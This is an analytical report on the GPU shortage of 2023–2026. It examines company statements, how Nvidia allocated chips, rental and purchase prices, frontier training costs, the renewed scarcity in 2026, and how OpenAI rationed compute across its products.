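By April 2024 Microsoft's wording had changed, and Hood said near-term demand for AI was a bit higher than available capacity. She did not say whether the missing capacity was GPUs, buildings or power. AI services were contributing seven points of Azure's 31% growth, and Microsoft expected the shortfall to have some effect on the next quarter's growth, which it forecast at 30–31%.

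An analyst then asked whether more capacity would also increase sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Hood answered that she "would not say that there is a capacity constraint on the Copilots" and called them a real priority, according to Insider Monkey's transcript. If she was right, the shortage mainly affected Azure's other customers. But she had good reason to reassure large companies, because Microsoft was trying to sell them Copilot subscriptions.

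In July, Hood said demand for AI services still exceeded capacity. Microsoft had spent $19 billion on capital investment that quarter, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. About half went on building and leasing data centres, and most of the rest on servers. Hood expected the constraints to last through December and more AI capacity to arrive in the first half of 2025.

Nadella, the chief executive, told analysts on the same call that Microsoft bought most of its equipment only once it saw demand, and that it could leave a building partly finished until then. According to Microsoft's transcript, he put equipment at more than 60% of capital spending, somewhat above Hood's figure. A company that had to wait a long time for every GPU could hardly delay its purchases like this, which suggests that Microsoft could by then get servers faster than buildings. But analysts had been asking whether such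 large investments would pay off, so he may have made the spending sound more flexible than it was.

Microsoft gave an explicit explanation in October 2024, when an analyst asked Nadella what outside constraints the company faced. He said that demand had arrived quickly and that the constraints were "everything", then named data centres and power. He added that capacity leased from other companies was arriving late. He did not mention chips. Azure had grown by 34% at constant exchange rates, and Microsoft forecast growth of 31–32% for the next quarter. Hood put the underlying slowdown at one or two percentage points and said that late AI supply caused most of it.

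SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Microsoft blamed data-centre suppliers for delivering equipment late, but Nadella and Hood were less specific. A leased data centre can be late because the building is unfinished, the power company has not connected it, or the operator is waiting for GPUs, and neither executive said which had happened.

Several inputs, including chips and power, were probably scarce throughout 2023 and 2024, and the one that limited Microsoft changed as it received more GPUs. Microsoft had already listed land and energy among its dependencies in July 2023. *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage* reported that electricity was scarce that spring in Northern Virginia and Silicon Valley, two of the largest data-centre markets. TSMC still described its packaging capacity as "in great shortage" in July 2024. Smaller buyers may still have been waiting for chips when Microsoft was waiting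 for buildings.

### Amazon, Google and their customers

According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, The Information reported in spring 2023 that a surge in demand had surprised cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services and Azure. Some providers had ordered too few AI chips early on, and Nvidia typically took months to fill an order. The summary also mentions that Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its own teams.

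Google Cloud, which had its own TPUs, was the exception and said it could meet nearly all of its customers' demand. This claim conflicts with *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, in which Clay Pascal wrote in August 2023 that Google Cloud was effectively out of large blocks of H100s.

Both accounts could be accurate. They are several months apart, and Google would have counted a customer who accepted TPUs as served, but TPUs would not have helped a start-up whose software needed Nvidia's GPUs. Google may also have counted only existing customers, in which case its figures for unmet demand would have left out start-ups it turned away.

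Google's claim was also good advertising at a time when its rivals were turning customers away. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud provider, wanted its competitors' customers and so had a reason to say that those competitors lacked GPUs. McBee, one of its founders, told VentureBeat that leading AI laboratories had been using CoreWeave's H100s since April 2023, and that nobody would get H100s from Google until the last quarter of the year. He thought the same was true of Amazon.

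Start-ups and the companies that served them described the shortage in more detail. Yasyf Mohamedali, an engineer at the venture capital firm Root Ventures, said it was impossible to find servers without paying in advance or already knowing someone at the provider. Naveen Rao, who ran the AI company MosaicML, saw customers with multi-year commitments have more success getting large blocks of servers. Stephen Balaban of Lambda Labs said that smaller providers like his, which start-ups were turning to, were also struggling to keep up. Johnny Dallas, whose company Zeet automated cloud management, said that customers who did get servers often had too few.

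Sharon Zhou's remark about "who you know" fits this pattern. Zhou ran Lamini, a start-up that helped companies build their own AI models, and she said GPUs were like toilet paper during the pandemic. The comparison is apt because shoppers who feared a shortage bought early and made it worse.

The start-ups' accounts agree that GPUs were hard to get. Several people also independently said that money alone was not enough, and that commitments or contacts decided who was served. This suggests that sellers were allocating limited stock, more than it suggests ordinary complaints about cost. None of these people said how many GPUs they had requested, how many they received or how long they waited, so their accounts do not help to estimate the size of the shortage.

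Brian Venturo, CoreWeave's technology chief, told Barron's that start-ups were worried about not having enough GPUs to serve users if their products succeeded, Fox Business reported. Such a company might have had all the GPUs it needed at the time, but it had a reason to reserve more than it needed, and CoreWeave sold such reservations.

### Musk's complaint and Nvidia's denial

Musk made his comparison with drugs as a joke at the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit, a week after Altman's testimony, and gave no figures. He was also buying GPUs for X.AI, the company he was building to compete with OpenAI. If the anonymous account of his deal with Oracle is correct, he had recently obtained a large block of servers that other start-ups wanted, which would have contributed to the shortage he described. In 2024 he made more specific statements about the GPUs used to train Grok 2, one of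 his company's models.

Boyle, who ran the Nvidia division that sells complete DGX servers, gave the clearest denial. He said in the same VentureBeat article that Nvidia was building plenty of GPUs and that cloud providers seemed short because they had already sold much of their capacity. He said his division had always responded to its customers, although an order for thousands of GPUs would take longer. He attributed the reported GPU shortage to a backlog of "some component on the board, not the GPU itself", and expected talk of it to fade as people separated the hype from cases where "somebody did bad planning".

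Boyle was right that the other components mattered, since one missing part can delay a whole server. But weeks earlier, TSMC had told investors that its packaging could hardly keep up with orders. Nvidia cannot sell an H100 until TSMC has packaged it, so the shortage of packaging was also a shortage of GPUs.

Boyle's account seems to deny a shortage, but it is also compatible with one. If cloud providers had sold most of their GPUs in advance, a start-up arriving in August would have found none left at the listed price. That meets the definition of a shortage, even if that start-up could have avoided the problem by planning better. *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, another DeepLearning.AI item, drew much the same conclusion from his remarks, noting that start-ups that needed thousands of H100s had few options. It also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that the H100 would remain sold out into 2024.

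### Reasons to exaggerate or play it down

CoreWeave had the most to gain from talk of scarcity, because it could charge more for its servers while GPUs were hard to find. It had also borrowed $2.3 billion using H100s as collateral, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, and its lenders could feel safer while the chips were scarce. McBee said CoreWeave's revenue had been $30 million in 2022 and would reach $500 million in 2023, with nearly $2 billion already contracted for 2024. These contracts are better evidence of a shortage than the company's comments, because customers who commit billions of dollars in advance probably expect trouble getting GPUs otherwise.

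Other people VentureBeat quoted on the shortage had a financial stake in products that could ease it. David Katz, an investor who spoke of an "insatiable appetite for compute", had backed CentML, a company that helped AI models run on fewer or older GPUs. Sid Sheth, who said that GPU capacity could not keep up with a sudden rise in users, was developing a competing chip for inference. Neither was necessarily wrong, but a journalist looking for comments on a shortage is likely to find many people with similar interests.

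A shortage is a convenient explanation for an AI developer's slow answers, usage limits or late products, because the alternatives might be poor planning or a disappointing model. It can also help a company raise money, since the company can tell investors that it would grow faster with more GPUs. Altman cited the shortage as evidence that OpenAI was not trying to hook its users. These motives don't make his statement false. As OpenAI's chief executive, he would have known whether the company was short of GPUs, and he made the statement under oath.

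Microsoft had reasons both to emphasize its shortage and to play it down. A lack of capacity is one of the more flattering explanations for slowing growth, because it implies that sales are only delayed, and it also helps to justify heavy spending. But a cloud provider that sounds too short of capacity may drive customers to a competitor, which could be why Hood said in April 2024 that demand was "a bit higher" than capacity. Nvidia also had a reason to play the shortage down, since customers who expected to wait a year for H100s might have put more effort into using AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

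Spending is one check on these statements. Microsoft's capital investment rose from $11.2 billion in the July–September quarter of 2023 to $20 billion in the same quarter of 2024. This makes it unlikely that the constraint was just an excuse for weak sales, because Microsoft would have had little reason to keep increasing its spending on servers for AI services if customers had lost interest in them. The increase does not prove that Microsoft was short of GPUs, since a company can also invest for demand that never arrives.

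### How many separate reports there are

The record looks larger than it is because the same few statements appear in so many places. Pascal's guess that buyers wanted about 432,000 H100s is the clearest example. VentureBeat repeated it in August 2023 without naming him and described the author as someone thought to be a poster on the forum Hacker News. *GPU Shortage Intensifies* then repeated it in a summary of VentureBeat's reporting. Both included his warning that the figure was a guess, but a reader who found it in three places might still have taken it for a consensus. Some of the figures in circulation for Meta and Anthropic also come from this estimate, and they are his guesses, not statements by either company.

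Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher who shared Pascal's post, called the question of who was getting H100s the "top gossip" of Silicon Valley. People who hear the same gossip can sincerely repeat it to different journalists, and their accounts will agree whether or not it is true. This is a much bigger problem for claims about other companies' supplies, such as McBee's about Google and Amazon, than for people's accounts of their own attempts to get servers.

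OpenAI and Microsoft are not fully independent sources. Microsoft stated in its 2023 report that Azure ran all of OpenAI's workloads, so when Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was short of GPUs, he was talking about GPUs in Microsoft's data centres. When Hood later spoke of limited AI capacity, she was describing a pool that was also used by OpenAI, Microsoft's largest AI customer.

Excluding repeated claims, the evidence comes from three sources, each describing its own dealings. TSMC could not package enough processors for its customers, Microsoft sold more AI services when additional GPUs arrived, and start-ups could not rent large blocks of servers without commitments or contacts. All three accounts would be hard to explain without a real shortage of GPUs in 2023. The evidence for 2024 is less specific because Microsoft had stopped saying what kind of capacity it lacked. The best evidence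 that chips themselves were still scarce that year comes from TSMC.

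## Who got the chips, and what did they pay?

Most H100s went to a few very large companies. Nvidia considered who would use the chips, how much the buyer would commit and, by some accounts, whether the buyer was designing a competing chip, rather than simply selling to the highest bidder. Smaller companies mostly rented H100s from cloud providers, and rental prices rose and fell much more than Nvidia's prices.

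### How Nvidia allocated H100s

Clay Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* gives the most detailed public account of how Nvidia allocated the chips. Nvidia gave each customer an allocation, but a cloud provider could get more by naming an end user that Nvidia wanted to supply. If Azure asked for 10,000 H100s for Inflection, for example, Nvidia might supply them on top of Azure's usual share. A request for 10,000 H100s for Azure's customers in general would come out of that share. According to Pascal, Nvidia preferred well-known brands and start-ups with strong pedigrees. Buyers also got more if they placed larger orders, paid more in advance and looked financially safe.

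Pascal learned this from executives at cloud companies. They knew what Nvidia asked of them, so the account is fairly reliable on the importance of end users and advance payment, but they could only guess why a competitor had received more chips. Nvidia has published no allocation rules, although Huang's remark about unready data centres suggests that the company considered whether a customer could use the chips yet.

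One of these guesses, which Pascal labelled as speculation, is that Nvidia favoured clouds without rival chips. Amazon and Google were already renting out their own accelerators, which took sales from Nvidia. Microsoft was still developing one, and Oracle and CoreWeave had none. Pascal thought Oracle and Microsoft were on better terms with Nvidia than Google and Amazon. A cloud executive agreed about Oracle but also called this speculation.

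The order in which clouds introduced the H100 gives the theory some support. According to Pascal, CoreWeave was first because Nvidia had supplied it early. Microsoft announced a preview on 13 March 2023, and Oracle, Lambda and Amazon made announcements on 21 March. Google followed with a private preview on 10 May. Nvidia also chose Oracle as the first host for DGX Cloud, its own rental service. Microsoft and Google were to follow, but not Amazon.

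This order has other possible explanations. Google and Amazon used their own networking designs and adopted InfiniBand more slowly, so their H100 servers may have needed more engineering. Amazon announced its preview on the same day as Oracle, which would be surprising if Nvidia strongly preferred Oracle. Nvidia had also invested in CoreWeave and could have favoured it for that reason alone. It had another reason to supply small clouds, since it would otherwise depend on a few huge customers that could eventually replace its chips with their own.

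Nvidia did not always decide who ended up with its chips. Cloud providers divided their allocations among their own customers, and Musk redirected H100s reserved for Tesla to his other companies.

### How many chips each company had

Few companies published their holdings, so most of the figures are outsiders' estimates. Pascal's figures from August 2023 are rough guesses based on conversations. The research firm Omdia estimated purchases for 2023 and 2024 from companies' capital spending, server shipments and information from suppliers. Omdia's 2024 figures, which the Financial Times published that December, cover Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

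| Company | H100s held or booked, August 2023 (Pascal) | H100s bought in 2023 (Omdia) | Hopper GPUs bought in 2024 (Omdia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 10,000–40,000 | 150,000 | 485,000 |
| Meta | – | 150,000 | 224,000 |
| Google | about 25,000 | 50,000 | 169,000 |
| Amazon | – | 50,000 | 196,000 |
| Oracle | similar to Microsoft | 50,000 | – |
| CoreWeave | 35,000–40,000, from bookings | 40,000 | – |
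| Inflection | 22,000 due by December | – | – |

Meta's figures are the easiest to check. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents including its other chips. Omdia's two annual figures for Meta add up to 374,000, close to Zuckerberg's 350,000. Omdia may have used his statement in making its estimates, so the match is not fully independent confirmation.

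The figures for Microsoft are further apart, with Omdia's estimate for 2023 roughly four to fifteen times Pascal's guess in August. Nvidia's deliveries rose steeply in the second half of the year, which would explain some of the gap, but Pascal may also have guessed too low. Both sources place Microsoft among the largest holders. Microsoft also rented GPUs from CoreWeave, so it could use more than it bought.

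Neither set of figures suggests that Nvidia left Google and Amazon badly short of GPUs. Omdia estimates that both companies, like Microsoft, more than tripled their purchases in 2024. They bought far fewer GPUs than Microsoft, but they needed fewer because they also used their own chips. Omdia estimates that Google installed about 1.5 million of these in 2024 and Amazon about 1.3 million. Many were much less powerful than an H100, so the totals can't be added to the GPU counts, but counting only Nvidia's chips still badly understates Google's computing capacity.

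CoreWeave reported in its prospectus that it was running more than 250,000 GPUs of all types at the end of 2024. This is better evidence than Pascal's figure, which counted H100s that were booked but not yet running. CoreWeave had been tiny two years earlier, and its growth is a sign of how much Nvidia's willingness to supply small cloud companies changed the market.

The figure for Inflection is a forecast by its chief executive, Suleyman. Pascal says the company trained a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 3,500 H100s. Its large supply of chips did not secure its future as a model developer, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff.

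Other start-ups had far less. Pascal estimated that the image-generation company Stability AI had about 5,000 A100s, equivalent to about 1,600 H100s. He reported that start-ups adapting existing models usually ordered dozens or a few hundred H100s, while those training their own ordered thousands.

Universities had even fewer GPUs. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 in total. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s that month, which was large for a university. Running continuously, that cluster would take almost 12 years to match the GPU-hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Scarcity was only part of the reason, since most universities could not have afforded a cluster like Meta's, with 16,000 H100s, even if there had been no shortage.

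### Deals that exchanged equity for compute

A developer could avoid the queue for chips by selling a stake in itself to a cloud provider. In these deals, the developer also agrees to buy computing from the provider, often for years, so much of the investment comes back to the provider as revenue. The developer gets chips it could not have paid for from its own income. The provider benefits if the developer succeeds, and it gains a customer that justifies building more data centres.

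Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2023 it announced a further investment over several years, which press reports put at $10 billion. In November, Semafor reported that much of this money came as cloud computing instead of cash. The arrangement gave OpenAI access to Microsoft's allocation of GPUs, and Pascal wrote that most of Azure's H100s were going to OpenAI.

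Anthropic made deals with two cloud providers. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic named Amazon its primary cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's Trainium chips. A month later, according to the Wall Street Journal, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion, including $500 million immediately. Anthropic was already a Google Cloud customer. In November 2024 Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion.

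The two deals also gave Anthropic access to Trainium chips and TPUs, which Nvidia did not allocate, while Nvidia's allocation limited every developer that used only GPUs. Anthropic was still exposed to the shortage because TSMC packaged Trainium chips and TPUs on the same lines as Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's engineers also had to make their software work on several kinds of hardware.

None of these companies said how many chips the investments would buy, so outsiders can't calculate the price developers paid per GPU-hour. In effect, the developers paid partly in shares. A provider reluctant to raise its list prices could still get more for scarce GPUs by accepting shares from a promising customer. A start-up with less attractive shares, or a university with none, could not compete on those terms.

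Nvidia similarly invested in both Inflection and CoreWeave, and Inflection rented H100s from CoreWeave. A cloud executive told Pascal that Nvidia liked to guarantee GPUs to rising AI companies, many of which it had close ties with.

Most start-ups had to offer a long commitment instead. Eugene Cheah wrote in *$2 H100s* (2024) that providers in 2023 pushed for three- to five-year contracts at more than $4 per GPU-hour, typically with 50–100% paid up front. At $4, 1,000 GPUs for three years cost $105 million, so the deposit would have been more than $50 million. Pascal described smaller contracts, worth $10–50 million over three years, for "a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs". A few thousand looks doubtful, since even at $2 per GPU-hour, $50 million pays for only about 950 GPUs for three years.

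### Prices for buying and renting

In 2023 a DGX H100, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, cost $460,000, including $100,000 for required support, according to Pascal. Start-ups in Nvidia's support programme got about $50,000 off, but only on their first eight servers. Servers from other manufacturers cost $300,000–380,000. Single H100 cards, a slower version that fits an ordinary server, sold for $30,000–32,000. Some resellers asked for more, and in April 2023 CNBC found H100s on eBay for over $40,000. Those were asking prices for a handful of cards, so they are weak evidence of what large buyers paid.

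Most of the price was profit for Nvidia and its partners. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that manufacturing a cluster of DGX H100 servers cost about $8,700 per GPU. The buyer of a DGX paid $45,000 per GPU, excluding support. Scarcity probably helped Nvidia charge so much, but so did the lack of a good alternative for training, and the price alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

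Rental prices moved much more. Cheah, who runs an AI company that rents GPUs, wrote that H100s originally rented for about $4.70 an hour and for more than $8 at the height of demand. By early 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85. In August 2024, buyers bidding for small numbers of GPUs for a few days or weeks could find them for $1–2. By October, seven resale markets offered H100s for less than $2.

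The $8 and $2 prices are for different products. Desperate founders paid $8 for immediate access, while $2 was the price of small, short rentals of GPUs that someone else had already paid for. Large clusters with fast networks still cost at least $2.90 in late 2024. Comparing $4.70 with $2.85 is fairer and gives a fall of about 40%.

Cheah is the only source for the $8 peak, and he is careless with some of his numbers. He writes that rental companies could eventually make over $100,000 a year from each GPU, but even at $8 an hour, a GPU in constant use brings in only $70,000. His account of falling prices is more reliable because other sources support it. Patel, Chen and Nishball wrote in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* in March 2025 that the exuberance in the GPU rental market had cooled off.

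Advertised prices can also mislead. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers seldom change their hourly list prices, so in a shortage GPUs sell out before list prices rise. Companies negotiate most rentals privately, for terms of six months or longer. Quotes varied widely in 2023. One of Pascal's sources said Oracle asked nearly $4 an hour for an A100, almost twice Google's quote for the same hardware and commitment.

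### Why small buyers got relief first

The shortage showed its first clear signs of easing in early 2024. Citing The Information, Tom's Hardware reported in *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* that lead times had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4. Some companies were reselling H100s or cutting their orders because GPUs were easier to get and expensive to leave idle. Amazon had started letting customers book GPUs for short periods. But developers of large language models still waited months for big clusters, and Nvidia's prices had not fallen.

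Some of the H100s that customers ordered in 2023 arrived after long delays, and by then some customers no longer needed them. Cheah explains that many start-ups had planned to train their own models, but once Meta and others released good models that anyone could download, it was cheaper to adapt, or fine-tune, one of those. Training even a small model from scratch took at least 16 servers, or 128 GPUs, while fine-tuning usually took one server and rarely more than four.

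These start-ups had already paid for their GPUs, often for three years. Any rent was better than none, so they undercut the regular providers. Cheah calculated that a company buying new H100s would lose money at rents below $1.65 an hour, and would need $2.85 to beat the stock market, even if it rented out every GPU all the time.

The clusters they offered typically had 8–64 servers, or 64–512 GPUs. That was enough for fine-tuning or running a finished model, but far too small for a training run like Meta's, which would have needed 32 of the largest clusters linked together. Buyers that only wanted to run models could also choose cheaper GPUs or AMD's chips. AMD's chips were a bigger risk for frontier developers because few companies had trained a large model on them.

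Frontier developers also needed more chips each year. Meta used 2,048 A100s, equivalent to about 650 H100s, for LLaMA 65B in early 2023, and up to 25 times as much hardware for Llama 3.1 405B. Cheah writes that by 2024 existing clusters of about 1,000 servers were too small for the largest developers, which began building their own. Their old clusters then became available to everyone else. Chips therefore became easier for small buyers to get partly because frontier developers had outgrown the rental market, which is poor evidence that those developers had enough chips.

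### What a frontier training run cost

At the rental prices of 2023 and 2024, the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost:

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 30.84 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| $2 | $62 million |
| $4 | $123 million |
| $8 | $247 million |

The first and last rows are mostly illustrative. Nobody could have rented 16,384 linked H100s at the $2 price for small lots, and a developer that wanted that many for months would have negotiated a price well below $8. According to Microsoft's copy of the model card, the two smaller Llama 3.1 models took another 8.5 million GPU-hours, which adds $34 million at $4 an hour.

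Meta owned its GPUs, so it did not pay rent. An owner's main cost is the value that the hardware loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues calculate it approximately as:

**training cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32**

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term is the number of chip-years. The factor 0.32 is the yearly depreciation rate, based on how quickly newer chips offer more computing per dollar. At this rate, a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year.

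At $300,000–380,000 per server, each GPU cost $37,500–47,500. Cottier and colleagues add 23% for the network between servers, for a total of about $46,000–58,000. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3,521 chip-years, so the formula gives $52–66 million with new GPUs, or $1.70–2.15 per GPU-hour. With year-old GPUs, it gives $38–48 million. Electricity would add roughly a tenth, and the building and its staff would add more. Meta may have paid less than these prices because it bought so many GPUs.

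An owner therefore paid about half as much as someone renting at $4. Cottier and colleagues likewise found that, for the frontier models they studied, estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice as high as those based on hardware costs. Renters also pay for the provider's profit and for the hours when its GPUs are idle. When rents fell towards $2, most of the owner's advantage disappeared.

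During a shortage, depreciation understates what a training run costs a company that owns its GPUs. If the company could rent them out for $4 an hour, it gives up that income by using them for training. The market rental price is then the better measure of the run's cost, even though the forgone income never appears in the company's accounts.

Depreciation is also a poor guide to who can afford to train a frontier model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in depreciation and energy, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. A company that buys the hardware must pay the full price upfront, and recovers most of it by using the hardware for other work. Renting avoids the purchase, but in 2023 a company usually had to sign a three-year contract even if its training run would take only three months.

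From what is known about a few earlier models, Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring the total computing bill to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean 37–123 million GPU-hours, or about $150–490 million at $4 per GPU-hour. The researchers also found that staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of the four models they examined in detail.

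The cost of training frontier models was rising long before the shortage. Cottier and colleagues found that it had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016, doubling about every nine months. Paying $8 instead of $4 per GPU-hour would have raised a developer's costs about as much as nine months of that growth. High prices in 2023 made frontier training less affordable, but the growing size of training runs would soon have excluded most start-ups anyway.

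### Scarcity returned in 2026

H100 rental prices kept falling after 2024 and then recovered. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When it asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, so it knows the market well but also benefits from interest in it. By mid-October the actual transaction price was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53.

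These prices are far below those of 2023, but the H100 was by then an old chip. It is fairer to compare the 2023 prices with those of the newest GPUs, and in early 2026 some of Amazon's customers were paying $14 an hour for a Blackwell B200. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so the H100's rising price was a sign of a severe shortage.

In 2023 much of the demand came from companies that wanted to train new models. In 2026 SemiAnalysis attributed demand mainly to inference, especially for AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which work through long tasks and generate far more text than a chatbot does. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim explains why this growing demand is hard to meet: if ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times as much compute. Some of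 Claude's heaviest users reported in March that they were using up a five-hour usage limit in 20 minutes.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the world's capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, demand would almost triple relative to supply every year. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes, many of which come from small models that need little computing. Epoch AI also calculated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could meet total demand at the end of 2025 for short and medium-length requests. The article is therefore stronger evidence that a shortage was likely than that one had begun.

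In 2023 the main limits on supply were packaging and HBM, and TSMC had spare processor capacity. In 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that capacity on TSMC's most advanced processor lines was tight and that nearly every kind of memory was scarce. Contract prices for some ordinary server memory had risen about fivefold in a year. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud providers delayed or abandoned new clusters. Heim also lists electricity and gas turbines as bottlenecks.

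Even companies with huge numbers of chips had to ration them. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 9 October 2026) reported that Google had since cut the computing allocated to one of his teams in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

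Within weeks, prices for some of the newest chips were falling. The Chinese news service Cailian Press cited a report by The Information that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30–40% (财联社, 2026). The report attributed the drop mainly to a temporary surplus of chips in the United States, caused by new American export controls, and to weaker demand, caused by expensive credit and slow data-centre construction. SemiAnalysis measured a smaller fall of 10% in November for contracts on two Blackwell models, according to the financial site JRJ (金融界, 2026).

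Small buyers again seemed to benefit first. Musk said that prices were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs without especially fast networks, while rents for large, well-connected clusters were still rising sharply. He had an interest in saying so, since his company SpaceX had large clusters to rent out. But Cheah, who had described the glut of small clusters in 2024, told The Information that he had just signed contracts for Blackwell GPUs at 20% below October's average price.

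## How did companies divide scarce chips among products, research and safety work?

OpenAI's decisions about how to divide scarce GPUs are the best documented. It postponed features, closed ChatGPT's paid version to new subscribers for a month and, according to people familiar with the work, gave a safety team far less computing power than it had promised. These decisions are better evidence of a shortage than complaints about one, because the company lost money or goodwill by making them.

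### Why a popular product can starve research

A developer can't schedule a surge of users the way it schedules training runs. Suppose it has 20,000 GPUs, with 6,000 running its chatbot and 14,000 used for research. If use of the chatbot doubles, maintaining the same quality of service takes 12,000 GPUs and leaves 8,000 for research, a cut of 43%. New GPUs might take six months to arrive. Until then, the company can let the service get worse, turn customers away or take GPUs from its researchers. Research is often easier to cut because customers complain the same day, while the effects of postponing an experiment may not show for months.

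Small experiments are easier to postpone than large training runs, where taking GPUs away slows or stops the whole job. Small experiments also use most of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to smaller-scale tests, generating training data, basic research and similar work. OpenAI could therefore move many GPUs from research to serve a surge of users without disrupting its main training run.

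Inference used a large share of those GPUs, though not the largest. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, about a quarter of the combined total if it spent $5 billion on research and development. The projected share at Anthropic was higher a year later. Epoch AI cites projections of $4.1 billion for training in 2025 and derives about $2.7 billion for inference, which would be 40% of the two combined. These are annual totals, so inference could have taken a much larger share in some months.

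Token counts allow a rough comparison of the compute used for training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as in inference. Training one model therefore took as much compute as about 30 trillion tokens of inference, close to a year of OpenAI's output. The comparison assumes that the same model was used for both, but many of OpenAI's users were on smaller models than its best one.

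### The Humanloop account

In late May 2023, Sam Altman met about 20 developers and start-up founders in London. One of them was Raza Habib, chief executive of Humanloop, a start-up that worked with large language models. In a blog post, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023), Habib wrote that OpenAI was "extremely GPU-limited" and that this was delaying many of its short-term plans. Customers complained most about the slow and unreliable API, which developers use to access OpenAI's models from their own software. Altman attributed most of this to the GPU shortage.

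The post soon disappeared, but an archive had already saved a copy. A note on the page said that Humanloop had removed the post at OpenAI's request, according to *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2023). Neither Habib nor OpenAI immediately answered Fortune's questions. OpenAI may have objected only because the meeting was private, so the removal is weak evidence about whether the post was accurate.

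Habib named four things that OpenAI could not offer widely for lack of GPUs.

The first was a longer **context window**, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Most GPT-4 users had a window of 8,000 tokens. OpenAI had announced a 32,000-token version in March, but few customers had it. Long inputs need a lot of computation because of attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. Quadrupling the number of tokens requires up to 16 times as many comparisons, although most of the model's other work only quadruples.

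**Fine-tuning**, which adapts a model to a customer's own examples, was also short of GPUs. Habib added that OpenAI did not yet use efficient methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each customer needs a separate copy of the whole model, which takes up GPU memory. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it, so many customers can share one copy of the large model. For a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of numbers, the correction can be the product of two grids, 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000, which together hold 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Better software, and not only more GPUs, could therefore have eased this bottleneck.

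OpenAI also sold dedicated capacity, a private copy of a model, to customers who committed $100,000 in advance. A private copy occupies GPUs even when the customer isn't using it, which makes it hard to offer during a shortage.

The last item was **image input**. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 interpreting pictures in March 2023, but Altman said the company could not give everyone the feature until more GPUs came online, which he expected in 2024.

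| Item | Forecast in May 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | 100,000 to 1 million tokens plausible in 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens in November 2023 |
| Fine-tuning of the latest models | 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023; GPT-4 in a limited trial from November; GPT-4o in August 2024 |
| Dedicated capacity | No date; already on sale in small amounts | No launch to compare |
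| Image input | 2024 | Paying ChatGPT users from September 2023; developers from November |
| Cheaper, faster GPT-4 | 2023, the top priority | GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, at a third of GPT-4's price for input and half for output |

OpenAI mostly kept to this roadmap, and image input came early. Digital Trends (2023) reported a context window of 128,000 tokens, which was at the low end of the forecast but four times the size of the 32,000-token window that OpenAI could not offer widely in May. The main exception was fine-tuning for GPT-4, though a lack of GPUs may not have been the reason. OpenAI said in November that fine-tuning was not yet improving GPT-4 as much as it had improved GPT-3.5.

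The launches support Habib's account, since an invented or badly garbled version of a private roadmap would probably not have got so much right. They also suggest that the shortage delayed these features by months, not years. Image input reached paying users about six months after the demonstration, and OpenAI spent part of that time on safety work, such as keeping the model from identifying people in photographs. It is unclear how much sooner image input would have arrived with unlimited GPUs.

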